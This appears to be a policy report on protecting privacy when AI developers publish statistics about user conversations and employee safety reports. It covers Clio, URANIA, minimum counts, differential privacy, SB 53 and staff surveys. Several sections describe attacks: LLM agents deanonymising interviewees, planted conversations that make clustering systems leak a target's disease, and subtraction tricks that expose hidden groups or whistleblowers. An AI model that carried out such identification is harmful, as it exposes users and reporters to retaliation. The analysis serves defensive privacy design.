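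The researchers also built a version of the attack whose descriptions seemed harmless but still revealed the disease, which suggests that human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. With Claude models, this version worked on 25 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, almost as often as the obvious version. However, the researchers assumed that such descriptions would get past reviewers and did not test this.

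Sampling does not protect incident tables, because a developer normally counts every report. Anthropic's argument therefore supports its releases of conversation statistics but would not apply to a reporting channel that anyone can write to.

### Identifying people from interview transcripts

Developers and regulators may want to publish a few descriptions of incidents alongside their counts. Experiments on interview transcripts suggest that publishing such descriptions is far riskier than publishing the counts.

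In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI model asked professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, then had a language model with web search look for the publications. By Li's own check, the model found the right ones for six of the 24. Some were single-author dissertations. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so trying all 1,250 transcripts would have cost around $600.

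The redaction did not hide the participants. Anthropic replied that they had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

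In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct, though they could not verify them fully. To test the system against known answers, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The system correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. The researchers expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide.

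*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), the newest study, covers all 1,250 interviews. A match counted only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4 per cent, and scientists were matched more often than others. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the 43 matches are right.

Wen and Li therefore also made 822 artificial interviews, based on public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. Some models named the right person in 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Answers that the six strongest set-ups rated as highly confident were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong answers, without checking them, by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

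They then tried to protect 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. The table gives the average success rate across 12 set-ups.

| What they did to the transcript | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Masked names and similar identifiers | 62% |
| Masked identifiers and paraphrased the text | 46% |
| Removed phrases like those earlier attacks had used | 35% |
| Replaced true details with false ones | 34% |

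After names were masked, at least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85 per cent of the interviews, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a period of time. Incident reports consist largely of such phrases. Replacing them with false details protected identities about as well as any other method, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety report.

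Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced the average to 22 per cent. A publisher can't rely on that instruction, since an attacker can download a model and leave it out. Some models that followed it still found the person's name in their searches, or described the person closely enough for someone else to find them.

These experiments did not test tables of counts, which contain none of the phrases the models relied on. They do show that a minimum count does not protect descriptions published alongside the count. If a developer reports five incidents of one type and describes one of them in a paragraph, the other four do not make the person in that paragraph harder to identify. The risk from AI-written descriptions of groups falls between that of counts and that of individual descriptions, as the Imperial team showed when it recognised the software project from its phrasing.

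### Estimating how often a release exposes someone

A single correct identification disproves a promise that nobody can be identified, but it is weak evidence of how many people are at risk. Wen and Li found the right person in nearly half of their artificial interviews and a probable match in 3.4 per cent of the real ones. The real test used a weaker model and a stricter check, which explains part of the gap. The artificial interviews also described people with a public profile, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population.

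Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. If auditors try to identify *n* randomly chosen people and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failures it could be 1 per cent, or 2,500 conversations in a sample of 250,000. Even this calculation isn't possible for the Imperial audit, because the team was looking for anyone it could find and had no list of known users to test against.

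A developer could measure how easily reports can be recovered from a table by adding invented reports to a copy of its incident file, producing the table from that copy as usual and asking testers to recover them. It would have to state how many reports the testers tried to recover, what they knew beforehand and how often they were wrong. For a table of employee concerns, the testers should know what a colleague would know. The result would be the chance that someone with that knowledge succeeds if they attempt an attack, but none of these experiments measured how often people attempt one.

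## What AI developers publish from user conversations

Anthropic and Google use the systems that Annamalai and colleagues attacked to produce statistics they publish. Most describe ordinary use, such as how often people ask for help with code or schoolwork, and only a few concern safety. They still show which limits developers choose for themselves and how much detail remains after those limits are applied.

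### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic first described Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, in a sentence or two without names or other identifying details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers are close together, and divides the answers into groups called clusters.
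3. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A language model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, compares them with answers just outside it, and writes a title and description.
5. Another check by a language model removes descriptions that contain private information.
6. A language model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

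Because step 3 counts accounts as well as conversations, one person can't fill a cluster alone without opening many accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations, using a language model to rate the text at each stage. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. That share fell to about 1.5 per cent after step 1 and to zero in the final descriptions. But if clusters averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, there would be only about 50 final descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6 per cent. The rating model also did much the same job as the check in step 5, which missed every leak in later tests by Annamalai and colleagues.

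### The minimums that Anthropic states

Tamkin and colleagues describe the minimums for accounts and conversations but give neither number. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says only that each finding must represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs".

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic withhold the number of clusters because people who run networks of fake accounts could use it to keep their networks too small for Clio to notice. Publishing the minimum group size would also help an attacker plant just enough conversations to expose a target. But in the threat model for its 2026 releases, Anthropic assumes that attackers know everything about the method, and it treats no part of a study's configuration as secret. If the releases are safe on that assumption, publishing the minimum would not make them unsafe, and it would let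 readers judge what a missing category means.

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes a file in which each row gives one figure for one place and one type of use. A copy of the Index's documentation on the data platform Baselight lists minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state. *AI Economic Pulse*, an independent dashboard built on the February 2026 data, gives the same minimums and calls them a privacy rule.

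The documentation calls the minimums "minimum observations", which suggests that their purpose may be reliability. With 200 conversations, a share of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a smaller sample would make comparisons between countries less reliable. The minimums also count conversations, so they don't guarantee any particular number of people. The documentation mentions privacy filtering separately, but it uses the label "not_classified" both for data that Anthropic filtered for privacy and for data that it could not classify, so readers can't tell how much the privacy rules removed.

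### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review the results for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over what the researchers published.

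Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and altered or removed some. These are the shares for each group:

| Group | Sample | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude chats | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude chats | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

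The Oxford figures leave out one question that Anthropic removed entirely, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Where clusters described misuse, Anthropic shared what people had attempted and redacted only how they got around its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the releases contain the least information about how the safeguards fail. The redactions remove information beyond what the minimum count removes, and changing the minimum would not restore it.

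The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved tasks with serious consequences, such as work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. A minimum count does not weaken findings like these, because they cover more than 100,000 conversations.

### What Anthropic counts as a harm

Anthropic's threat model for the pilot lists four harms. The first is an attacker linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy. The second is inferring a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if no description states it. The third is learning something sensitive about the members of a small group, such as one local congregation. The fourth is *organisational disclosure*, or linking an identifiable organisation to an activity it has not made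 public.

The threat model sets no fixed group size for a successful attack. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people is much less serious if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship, which is a good argument against one minimum for every subject. A developer could require more people in a cluster about suicide or crime than in one about recipes, but it would then lose more of the clusters that matter for safety.

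Anthropic gives an example in which readers can recover a suppressed count, and it does not regard this as a harm in itself. In a cluster of 100 conversations, 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. That position is defensible for a random sample, because the reader has no idea who the frustrated user is, but it would not be defensible for a table of employee concerns.

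Anthropic has given no figure for the higher minimums it planned after the Imperial College audit.

The threat model also assumes that comparing studies won't help an attacker much, because each study draws a new random sample from a different period. Anthropic says it would reconsider this assumption if it ran several studies on one sample or followed people over time. Its other research is moving closer to those conditions. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a system that samples some conversations every day, and links survey answers to respondents' use of Claude. The daily samples may contain different conversations, but a heavy user will turn up in many of them, and a survey answer adds another attribute that could help single someone out.

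### How URANIA writes summaries from keywords

Clio gives a language model sentences about real conversations and tells it to leave out private details. URANIA, a system from Google researchers, never shows its summary-writing model any text from the conversations. Liu and colleagues explain that the system first finds cluster centres with a method that adds noise, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum.

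For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A language model then writes a summary from those keywords alone. If one user typed their name and diagnosis, the summary can't repeat them, because neither would be on the list. Researchers can also build the list from private conversations with added noise, which uses some of the privacy budget.

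The added noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran URANIA on a public collection of chats and compared its topics with those found by a version of Clio without added noise. At their weakest privacy setting, with a total epsilon of about 17, URANIA produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72 per cent of Clio's topics. At their strictest, with an epsilon of about 5, it produced 300 clusters and covered 8 per cent. A slight increase in privacy near the weakest setting cut the number of summaries by 11 per cent but topic coverage by 36 per cent, so the method may be dropping some kinds of conversation much more than others, though the researchers could not tell which.

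URANIA can also produce false topics. Noise sometimes raises an empty cluster's count above the minimum, and the system then generates a summary from random keywords. In a safety report, this would be a serious error if the false topic were something like explosives.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google system, avoids some of these problems by replacing the noisy clustering with noisy keyword counts. A language model then proposes topics from the common keywords. In the paper's tests, CALLIOPE generally matched or beat URANIA, especially at strict privacy settings, where URANIA's quality fell quickly. If the noise hides every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the categories still make sense but would probably omit a new kind of misuse.

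### What an epsilon of 0.04 covers

Google used URANIA in November 2026 to study how people create and edit images with its Gemini models. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 without looking at any image or prompt. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution, and measured how often users asked for things like different lighting or a new background.

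The study's statistics have a combined epsilon of at most 0.04. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular conversation took place, the statistics can raise that estimate to at most 51 per cent. This guarantee is exceptionally strong, but it applies to a single conversation. For a person with 25 conversations, the combined epsilon could be as high as 1. For 100 conversations it could be 4, which would allow an estimate to rise from 50 to 98 per cent. These are upper limits, and the real risk is probably much lower, but the 0.04 figure doesn't describe how well a heavy user is protected.

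It may seem odd that the image study found 800 usable clusters at 0.04 when URANIA lost most topics at 5. Random sampling probably explains part of the difference. If each conversation has a probability *q* of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample satisfies ε, the guarantee for the whole population is

ε′ = ln(1 + *q*(exp(ε) − 1))

If a developer sampled one conversation in 4,000, an analysis with an epsilon of 5 would have an overall epsilon of less than 0.04. An attacker can't learn much about any one conversation because it was almost certainly not in the sample. This guarantee holds as long as nobody knows which conversations were sampled, but it depends on having billions of conversations to draw from. A developer that counts all 140 of its incidents has a sampling rate (*q*) of 1 and gets no benefit from sampling.

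Google does not apply this standard to everything it publishes. For *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April. They removed personal details, summarised the conversations and discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 users, but did not claim an overall epsilon. The image study's minimum of 50 counts conversations, which could in principle all come from one user, so the minimum of 10 users would be the safer rule if the image study had not also added noise.

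### Figures from Microsoft and OpenAI

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) examines conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. It covers up to 250 users per country and leaves out countries with fewer than 50. This minimum protects small countries as a whole, but it may not protect individuals when results are broken down within a country. In a sample of 50 users, a published share of 2 per cent is one person.

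OpenAI's main study of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Automated classifiers sorted the messages so the researchers did not have to read them. The researchers also matched some accounts with employment data in a secure system to compare use across occupations. The system released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures closer to safety statistics in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI said at about the same time that ChatGPT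 had 800 million weekly users, so the first percentage represents roughly 560,000 people and each of the other two roughly 1.2 million.

Groups this large exceed every minimum count in use. OpenAI could also have added noise with almost no loss of accuracy. At ε = 1, with each user counted once, the margin of error would be about 3 people in 560,000.

Classifier errors are a much bigger problem. Suppose the true share is 0.07 per cent and the classifier finds every real case but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would then report about 0.17 per cent, and most of the people it counted would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. For a figure like this, readers need the classifier's error rates more than details of the privacy method.

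The table below compares the minimums.

| Release | Minimum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clio and the 2026 pilot | Not stated | Accounts and conversations |
| Anthropic Economic Index | 200 per country, 100 per US state | Conversations |
| Google's ATLAS | 10 per cluster | Users |
| Google's image study | 50 per cluster, plus noise | Conversations |
| Bing Copilot study | 50 per country | Users |
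| ChatGPT study, employment data | 100 per group | Users |

The numbers vary as much as those of the statistical offices and health agencies, and the developers give no calculation for them either. They also apply to different things, so a higher number in the table doesn't always mean better protection.

### Categories that nobody can check

In its announcement of the pilot results, Anthropic (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because privacy rules stop researchers from reading the conversations. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do the same, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

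They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with real Claude users. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also could not check their Gemini classifications against the conversations, and they describe their results as a rough guide to direction and order.

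Questions that force an answer are especially risky for safety statistics. If researchers ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault, however trivial, in every one. Even if 95 of 100 conversations went well, the release would describe 100 faults. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations that need attention.

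The labels are also exaggerated. Anthropic instructs the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically and to slightly favour labels that do so. This helps staff find abuse, but it also leads the model to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

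Two published tests measured how accurately Clio identifies the subject of a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known subjects, and Clio put 94 per cent in the right category. For artificial conversations on harmful subjects, the figure was 84 per cent. Anthropic says it did not validate Clio on questions about how Claude behaved or how the user felt, which a safety report would need to cover.

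Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to publish, so one label may cover several activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10 per cent of Claude chats cover more than one topic. If the share of conversations about self-harm rises from one release to the next, the cause could be a change in behaviour or just a different division of the data. A fixed yes-or-no question tracks trends better.

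A developer can check its categories without showing conversations to outsiders. In the original tests of Clio, Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations, half of them flagged by the company's safety systems, and found that 96 per cent of the summaries were accurate. A developer could have a few authorised employees run a similar check for each safety question and publish the error rates with the results. More people would then see private conversations, but a small random sample would expose few users, and the error rates would make the figures far more informative.

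### Business customers

The pilot left out Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and all use through its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their products. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers from their published results. ATLAS omits Google's enterprise platform. The researchers had no access to the content of paid API requests, so they could count those requests by country but not sort them by task.

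Some releases cover businesses. Anthropic (2026) included use by firms in its January Economic Index report, and the February data has a separate file on API use. These data describe the tasks businesses give Claude, but not how often Claude failed in, for example, a hospital's booking system or a bank's fraud checks.

This is a serious gap, because a model that acts inside a company's systems can do different kinds of damage from one that chats with a consumer. It also means developers have mostly avoided having to conceal which deployment their data came from. A category of 10,000 conversations from thousands of consumers is hard to trace to anyone, but if all 10,000 came from one insurer's claims assistant, the category's description alone might identify the insurer.

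### Common behaviour and rare incidents

Minimum counts withhold little information about things that millions of people do, but sampling makes them much stricter than they look. The study in the earlier example draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. The table shows how two invented minimums would affect behaviours of different frequency in that study.

| Conversations of this kind among 100 million | Expected in the sample | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 500 |
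|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | Visible | Visible |
| 70,000 | 175 | Visible | Hidden |
| 2,000 | 5 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 1 | Usually none | Hidden | Hidden |

A behaviour has to occur in about 20,000 conversations to reach a minimum of 50 in the sample, and in 200,000 to reach a minimum of 500. The frequency in the second row, 0.07 per cent, matches OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania. Raising Anthropic's minimums substantially could therefore hide a problem that affects hundreds of thousands of people on a large service, unless Anthropic also draws larger samples.

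If the developer counted every conversation instead of a sample, the total in the third row would be 2,000, which easily passes either minimum. But random sampling is also Anthropic's best defence against people who plant conversations, and it helps explain how Google could achieve such a small epsilon. A developer that wants to report uncommon harms has to give up some of that protection. It can limit the risk by publishing only a few totals, with added noise and no AI-written descriptions, for categories it fixed in advance. Planted conversations could then change a total but not reveal a target's words.

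None of this addresses a single conversation in which a model gives someone real help with a weapon. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A behaviour may therefore have occurred even if its category is missing from one of these releases.

For its own safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimums or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines. It published a short description of the case, without a count. This was safe because there was no private individual to protect, but a description of one user's conversation about a weapon could let readers identify that user.

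## Counting confidential reports from employees

Conversation statistics can draw on millions of users who don't know one another, but a manager trying to work out which employee reported a concern already knows who worked on which project, who was on leave and who objected in the last meeting.

The likely harm is retaliation, which takes less certainty than the British intruder test requires. A manager can give someone a bad review or a dull project on suspicion alone. If the suspicion is wrong, publishing the statistic has hurt an employee who never reported anything.

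### Five reports from a team of twelve

Suppose five members of a 12-person safety team each raise a concern in the same quarter, and the developer publishes the team's count. The count meets a minimum of five, but a manager with no other information can infer a 42 per cent chance that any given member filed a report. If the manager can rule out four people, because two were on leave, one had just joined and one ran the project the concerns were about, the chance for each of the other eight rises to 63 per cent.

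Further details about the reports can narrow the search to one person.

| What the developer adds | What the manager knows | Who could have filed that report |
|---|---|---|
| One concern arrived in the first week of May | Three members worked on the disputed test that week | 3 people |
| One concern was about access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | Two members have that access | 2 people |
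| A second table, by seniority, shows that 80% of the team's concerns came from staff below principal level | The team has one principal researcher | 1 person |

In the last row, 80 per cent of five is four, so the fifth report came from the principal researcher. The date and topic together could also identify someone. If both relate to the same concern, and only one of the three people who worked on the test can access the weights, the manager can identify the reporter.

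The same five reports would be much safer in a larger group. If they could have come from anyone in a company of 3,000, the chance that any given employee had filed one would be under 0.2 per cent. More reports from the same small team would be less safe, yet a minimum count that allows five reports would also allow ten or twelve. If ten of the twelve members filed reports, the chance for each member would be 83 per cent, and if all twelve did, the manager could be certain that everyone had filed one.

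A developer therefore has to consider how many people could have filed a report, as well as how many did. It could, for example, publish a count only if the reporters make up at most 10 per cent of the eligible group. If five people filed reports, the group would need to have at least 50 members.

The eligible group may be smaller than the whole company. If only 60 of the 3,000 employees work on catastrophic risks, readers will assume that reports about those risks came from them. With five such reports, readers would put the chance that any given one of the 60 filed a report at about 8 per cent.

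### The minimums in large staff surveys

Large employers face a similar problem when they publish staff survey results. The US Office of Personnel Management ran a yearly survey of government employees, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), which about 674,000 people completed in 2024. The National Institutes of Health's leaflet for staff, *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), explained that agencies received results for work units of ten, not for individuals. England's National Health Service (NHS) surveys about 750,000 staff a year. Under the NHS Staff Survey's *Guidance for Organisations 2026* (2026), the NHS withholds results for any group with fewer than ten responses, to protect people and because results from such small groups are unreliable.

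These minimums don't transfer directly to reports of concerns, because who raised a concern is itself confidential. A survey invites everyone, so responding reveals nothing about a person's opinions. A survey's minimum of ten is therefore more like a minimum for the number of people eligible to report, which the 12-person safety team could meet.

The surveys must also stop readers from finding small groups by subtraction. OPM's *2024 Office of Personnel Management Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report* (2024) gives two examples, each with 100 respondents.

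| Position | First example | Published | Second example | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-supervisor | 50 | Hidden | 60 | 60% |
| Team leader | 25 | Hidden | 25 | 25% |
| Supervisor | 15 | Hidden | 10 | 10% |
| Manager | 8 | Hidden | 3 | Hidden |
| Senior leader | 2 | Hidden | 2 | Hidden |

OPM treats fewer than four responses as too few. In the first example, only the senior leaders fall below that number. If OPM hid only their percentage, readers could work it out by subtracting the others from 100, so OPM hides the results for the whole question. In the second example, two groups are too small, and OPM hides only those two.

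The first approach is safe, but it hides the figures for 98 people to protect two. The second gives weaker protection. OPM leaves the numbers of people out of its reports, but a reader who learned that 100 people had answered could work out that the two hidden groups contained five people in total. Because each group has fewer than four, one must have three and the other two. This hardly matters in a table of job levels, but in a table of who raised safety concerns, it would show that either two or three managers had complained.

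OPM also released a public file of individual answers. The file named work units only down to one level below the agency, and only if they had at least 500 respondents. It gave age only as over or under 40. If fewer than five people still shared the same work unit and personal details, software blanked out one detail at a time until they matched a larger group. A developer that copied the 500-respondent rule could rarely name a safety team.

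The NHS limits subtraction mainly by restricting how finely anyone can divide the results. An employer can choose up to two breakdowns for its published report, such as by directorate and by location, and can't change the groups after the survey closes. Each group must have at least ten staff. According to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025), each employer's online dashboard can break down results by only one personal characteristic at a time. A manager can look up results by age or by length of service, but not for young staff who joined recently.

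Subtraction may still reveal a hidden group's average score in a small organisation, because the breakdown report gives the number of responses and average score for each group it shows, and the organisation's overall average. Suppose 309 people respond, with an average score of 6.50 out of 10. One directorate has 180 responses and an average of 6.70, another has 120 and an average of 6.40, and the report hides the third because it has only nine.

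- All 309 scores add up to 309 × 6.50 = 2,008.5.
- The two visible directorates account for 180 × 6.70 + 120 × 6.40 = 1,974.
- The nine hidden scores therefore add up to 34.5, an average of about 3.8.

Because the averages are rounded to two decimal places, the calculated average for the hidden directorate has a margin of error of about 0.3, which is small enough for its manager to tell that staff are unhappy. If the visible directorates were ten times larger, the margin would be about 3.3 and the result would be almost useless. Hiding a second directorate's average would prevent the calculation. The NHS guidance also tells employers not to reverse-engineer hidden results, but this protects staff only if employers comply.

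### Who holds the raw answers

A minimum count protects employees from people who read the published table, but not from people who can open the underlying data. The NHS therefore has independent contractors collect the answers to its staff survey. The NHS Staff Survey (2026) promises staff that employers can't see who has responded or what any individual said.

The American arrangement has weakened. OPM's *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements 2026 and Beyond* (2026) announced that OPM would no longer run the FEVS and that agencies must conduct their own surveys. Its guidance for them, the *Employee Survey Playbook*, sets a minimum of ten respondents and recommends a higher one where a combination of personal details could identify someone. But it recommends linking answers to personnel databases where feasible, and acknowledges that such a survey can't be anonymous. Agencies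 are supposed to have employees with access to identifiable answers promise, orally or in writing, to share them only with people who need to know.

An AI developer that runs its own reporting channel is in the same position as these agencies. Hiring an outside firm to receive the reports and compile the statistics would protect employees from their managers better than raising the minimum group size from five to ten.

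### Whether employees believe the promise

A safe table is of little use if employees don't trust the reporting channel enough to use it. Some survey respondents clearly have doubts about confidentiality. OPM lists it among the most common subjects of questions to its help centre in 2024, particularly for members of small groups, and the NHS Staff Survey calls it a key concern for some staff.

The effect of promising anonymity on what people report is harder to estimate. About 42 per cent of federal employees responded to the 2024 survey, but people also ignore surveys because they are busy or think nothing will change. Both surveys promise everyone confidentiality, so their response rates don't show how much that promise matters. A developer could test the effect of anonymity by randomly offering some employees an anonymous form and others a confidential one that records their names, then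 comparing how many answer and how critical they are. Both forms should ask about something less risky than a real safety complaint, since the employees whose names are recorded would have less protection.

Distrust also makes the number of reports hard to interpret. A developer with no reports may have no problems, or its employees may be afraid to speak. A rise from 10 to 30 reports may mean that safety has deteriorated or that people have started to trust the channel.

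Both surveys include questions that would help readers tell the difference. The American one asks whether employees can disclose a suspected violation "without fear of reprisal". The NHS asks whether staff would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident their organisation would address them. A developer with 3,000 employees could publish company-wide answers to these questions with little risk. If many employees said they were afraid, readers would know not to take a low number of reports as good news. However, the employees with the least trust may not answer, so the survey could still make the channel look better than it is.

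A developer could also use the coin-flip method to ask employees whether they have ever kept a safety concern to themselves. With 1,000 respondents, the result would be too imprecise to detect a handful who had, but precise enough to show whether a fifth of the staff had.

### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), creates two separate sets of employee reports. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

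The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it doesn't have to show a report to any of them accused of wrongdoing in it.

That exception gives officers a new way to detect a withheld report by subtraction. If an officer receives four reports for a quarter and the developer then publishes a total of five, the officer can conclude that the missing report probably accuses them, and may guess who wrote it. Publishing only yearly totals wouldn't help, because the officer can add up the reports from four quarters. The developer could instead publish a range, such as "5–9", or add noise to the total.

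The law doesn't require developers to publish figures from the internal channel. It requires statistics on employees' reports only from the Attorney General, who must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the employee reports that office has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. The report must not compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets, but the law sets no minimum count and doesn't say how to anonymise the information.

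The Attorney General's statistics will cover a small group. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version protected employees generally and some contractors, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but the yearly report doesn't have to include them. The narrower definition also makes it easier to identify who made a report, because a manager can start with a short list of people in safety roles instead of the whole staff.

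Suppose the Attorney General reviews six reports in a year, from employees of three developers. Publishing only the total would reveal little. But if the published statistics showed that one of the six concerned the theft of a model, and only one developer had suffered such a theft, that developer's managers would know that one of their covered employees had reported to the state. They might have only a few dozen people to consider as the source.

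The total could also be incomplete, because it will leave out any concerns that employees raise only inside the company or with a federal authority. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law is unclear about whether employees should report to California's Attorney General or the U.S. Attorney General.

Some officials may see much more than the statistics. SB 53 exempts employee reports from public records requests, but it lets the Attorney General forward them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Attorney General must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list does not include employee confidentiality, although the rule for the yearly report does. Covered employees can also use the state's whistleblower hotline.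 Officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review of a call, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

An employee can sue a developer that retaliates. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the penalty at only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A large developer could easily afford the penalty for retaliation, so employees have to rely more on staying unidentified.

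### The European statistics

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is more specific about what governments should count. Each year, member states must send the European Commission certain figures if they are available centrally. These are the number of reports their authorities received, the number of investigations and proceedings that followed, the outcomes, and, where known, the financial damage and the sums recovered.

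These national totals can combine reports on subjects as different as food safety and financial services, so individual reporters are much harder to identify than in a Californian table about a few AI developers. For the same reason, the totals provide almost no information about AI. They also exclude reports that employees make only to their employer.

California could adopt the European measures without combining AI with other subjects. The Attorney General could state how many reports led to an investigation and how many led to enforcement, if the numbers were large enough. The public would learn more from these outcomes than from a total alone, especially since the Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear what will happen after an employee files a report.

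### What a developer can release

A developer with several thousand employees and a few dozen reports a year can publish useful figures at fairly low risk, if it keeps them broad.

| Subject | Safer figure | Riskier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | One company-wide total for the year | Counts by team, month or seniority |
| Outcomes | Number upheld at least in part, and number not upheld | A separate line for one dismissal |
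| Response times | Share of cases closed within 90 days | The longest case, or the median of a few cases |
| Topics | Two or three broad categories chosen in advance | A description of one concern |

Response times can reveal a single case. If five cases took 20, 35, 61, 90 and 240 days, the median of 61 days is the exact length of one of them. A manager who knows when that investigation began and ended could recognise it, and the table might then reveal its outcome. Publishing the share of cases closed within 90 days instead avoids this if there are enough cases on both sides of the limit.

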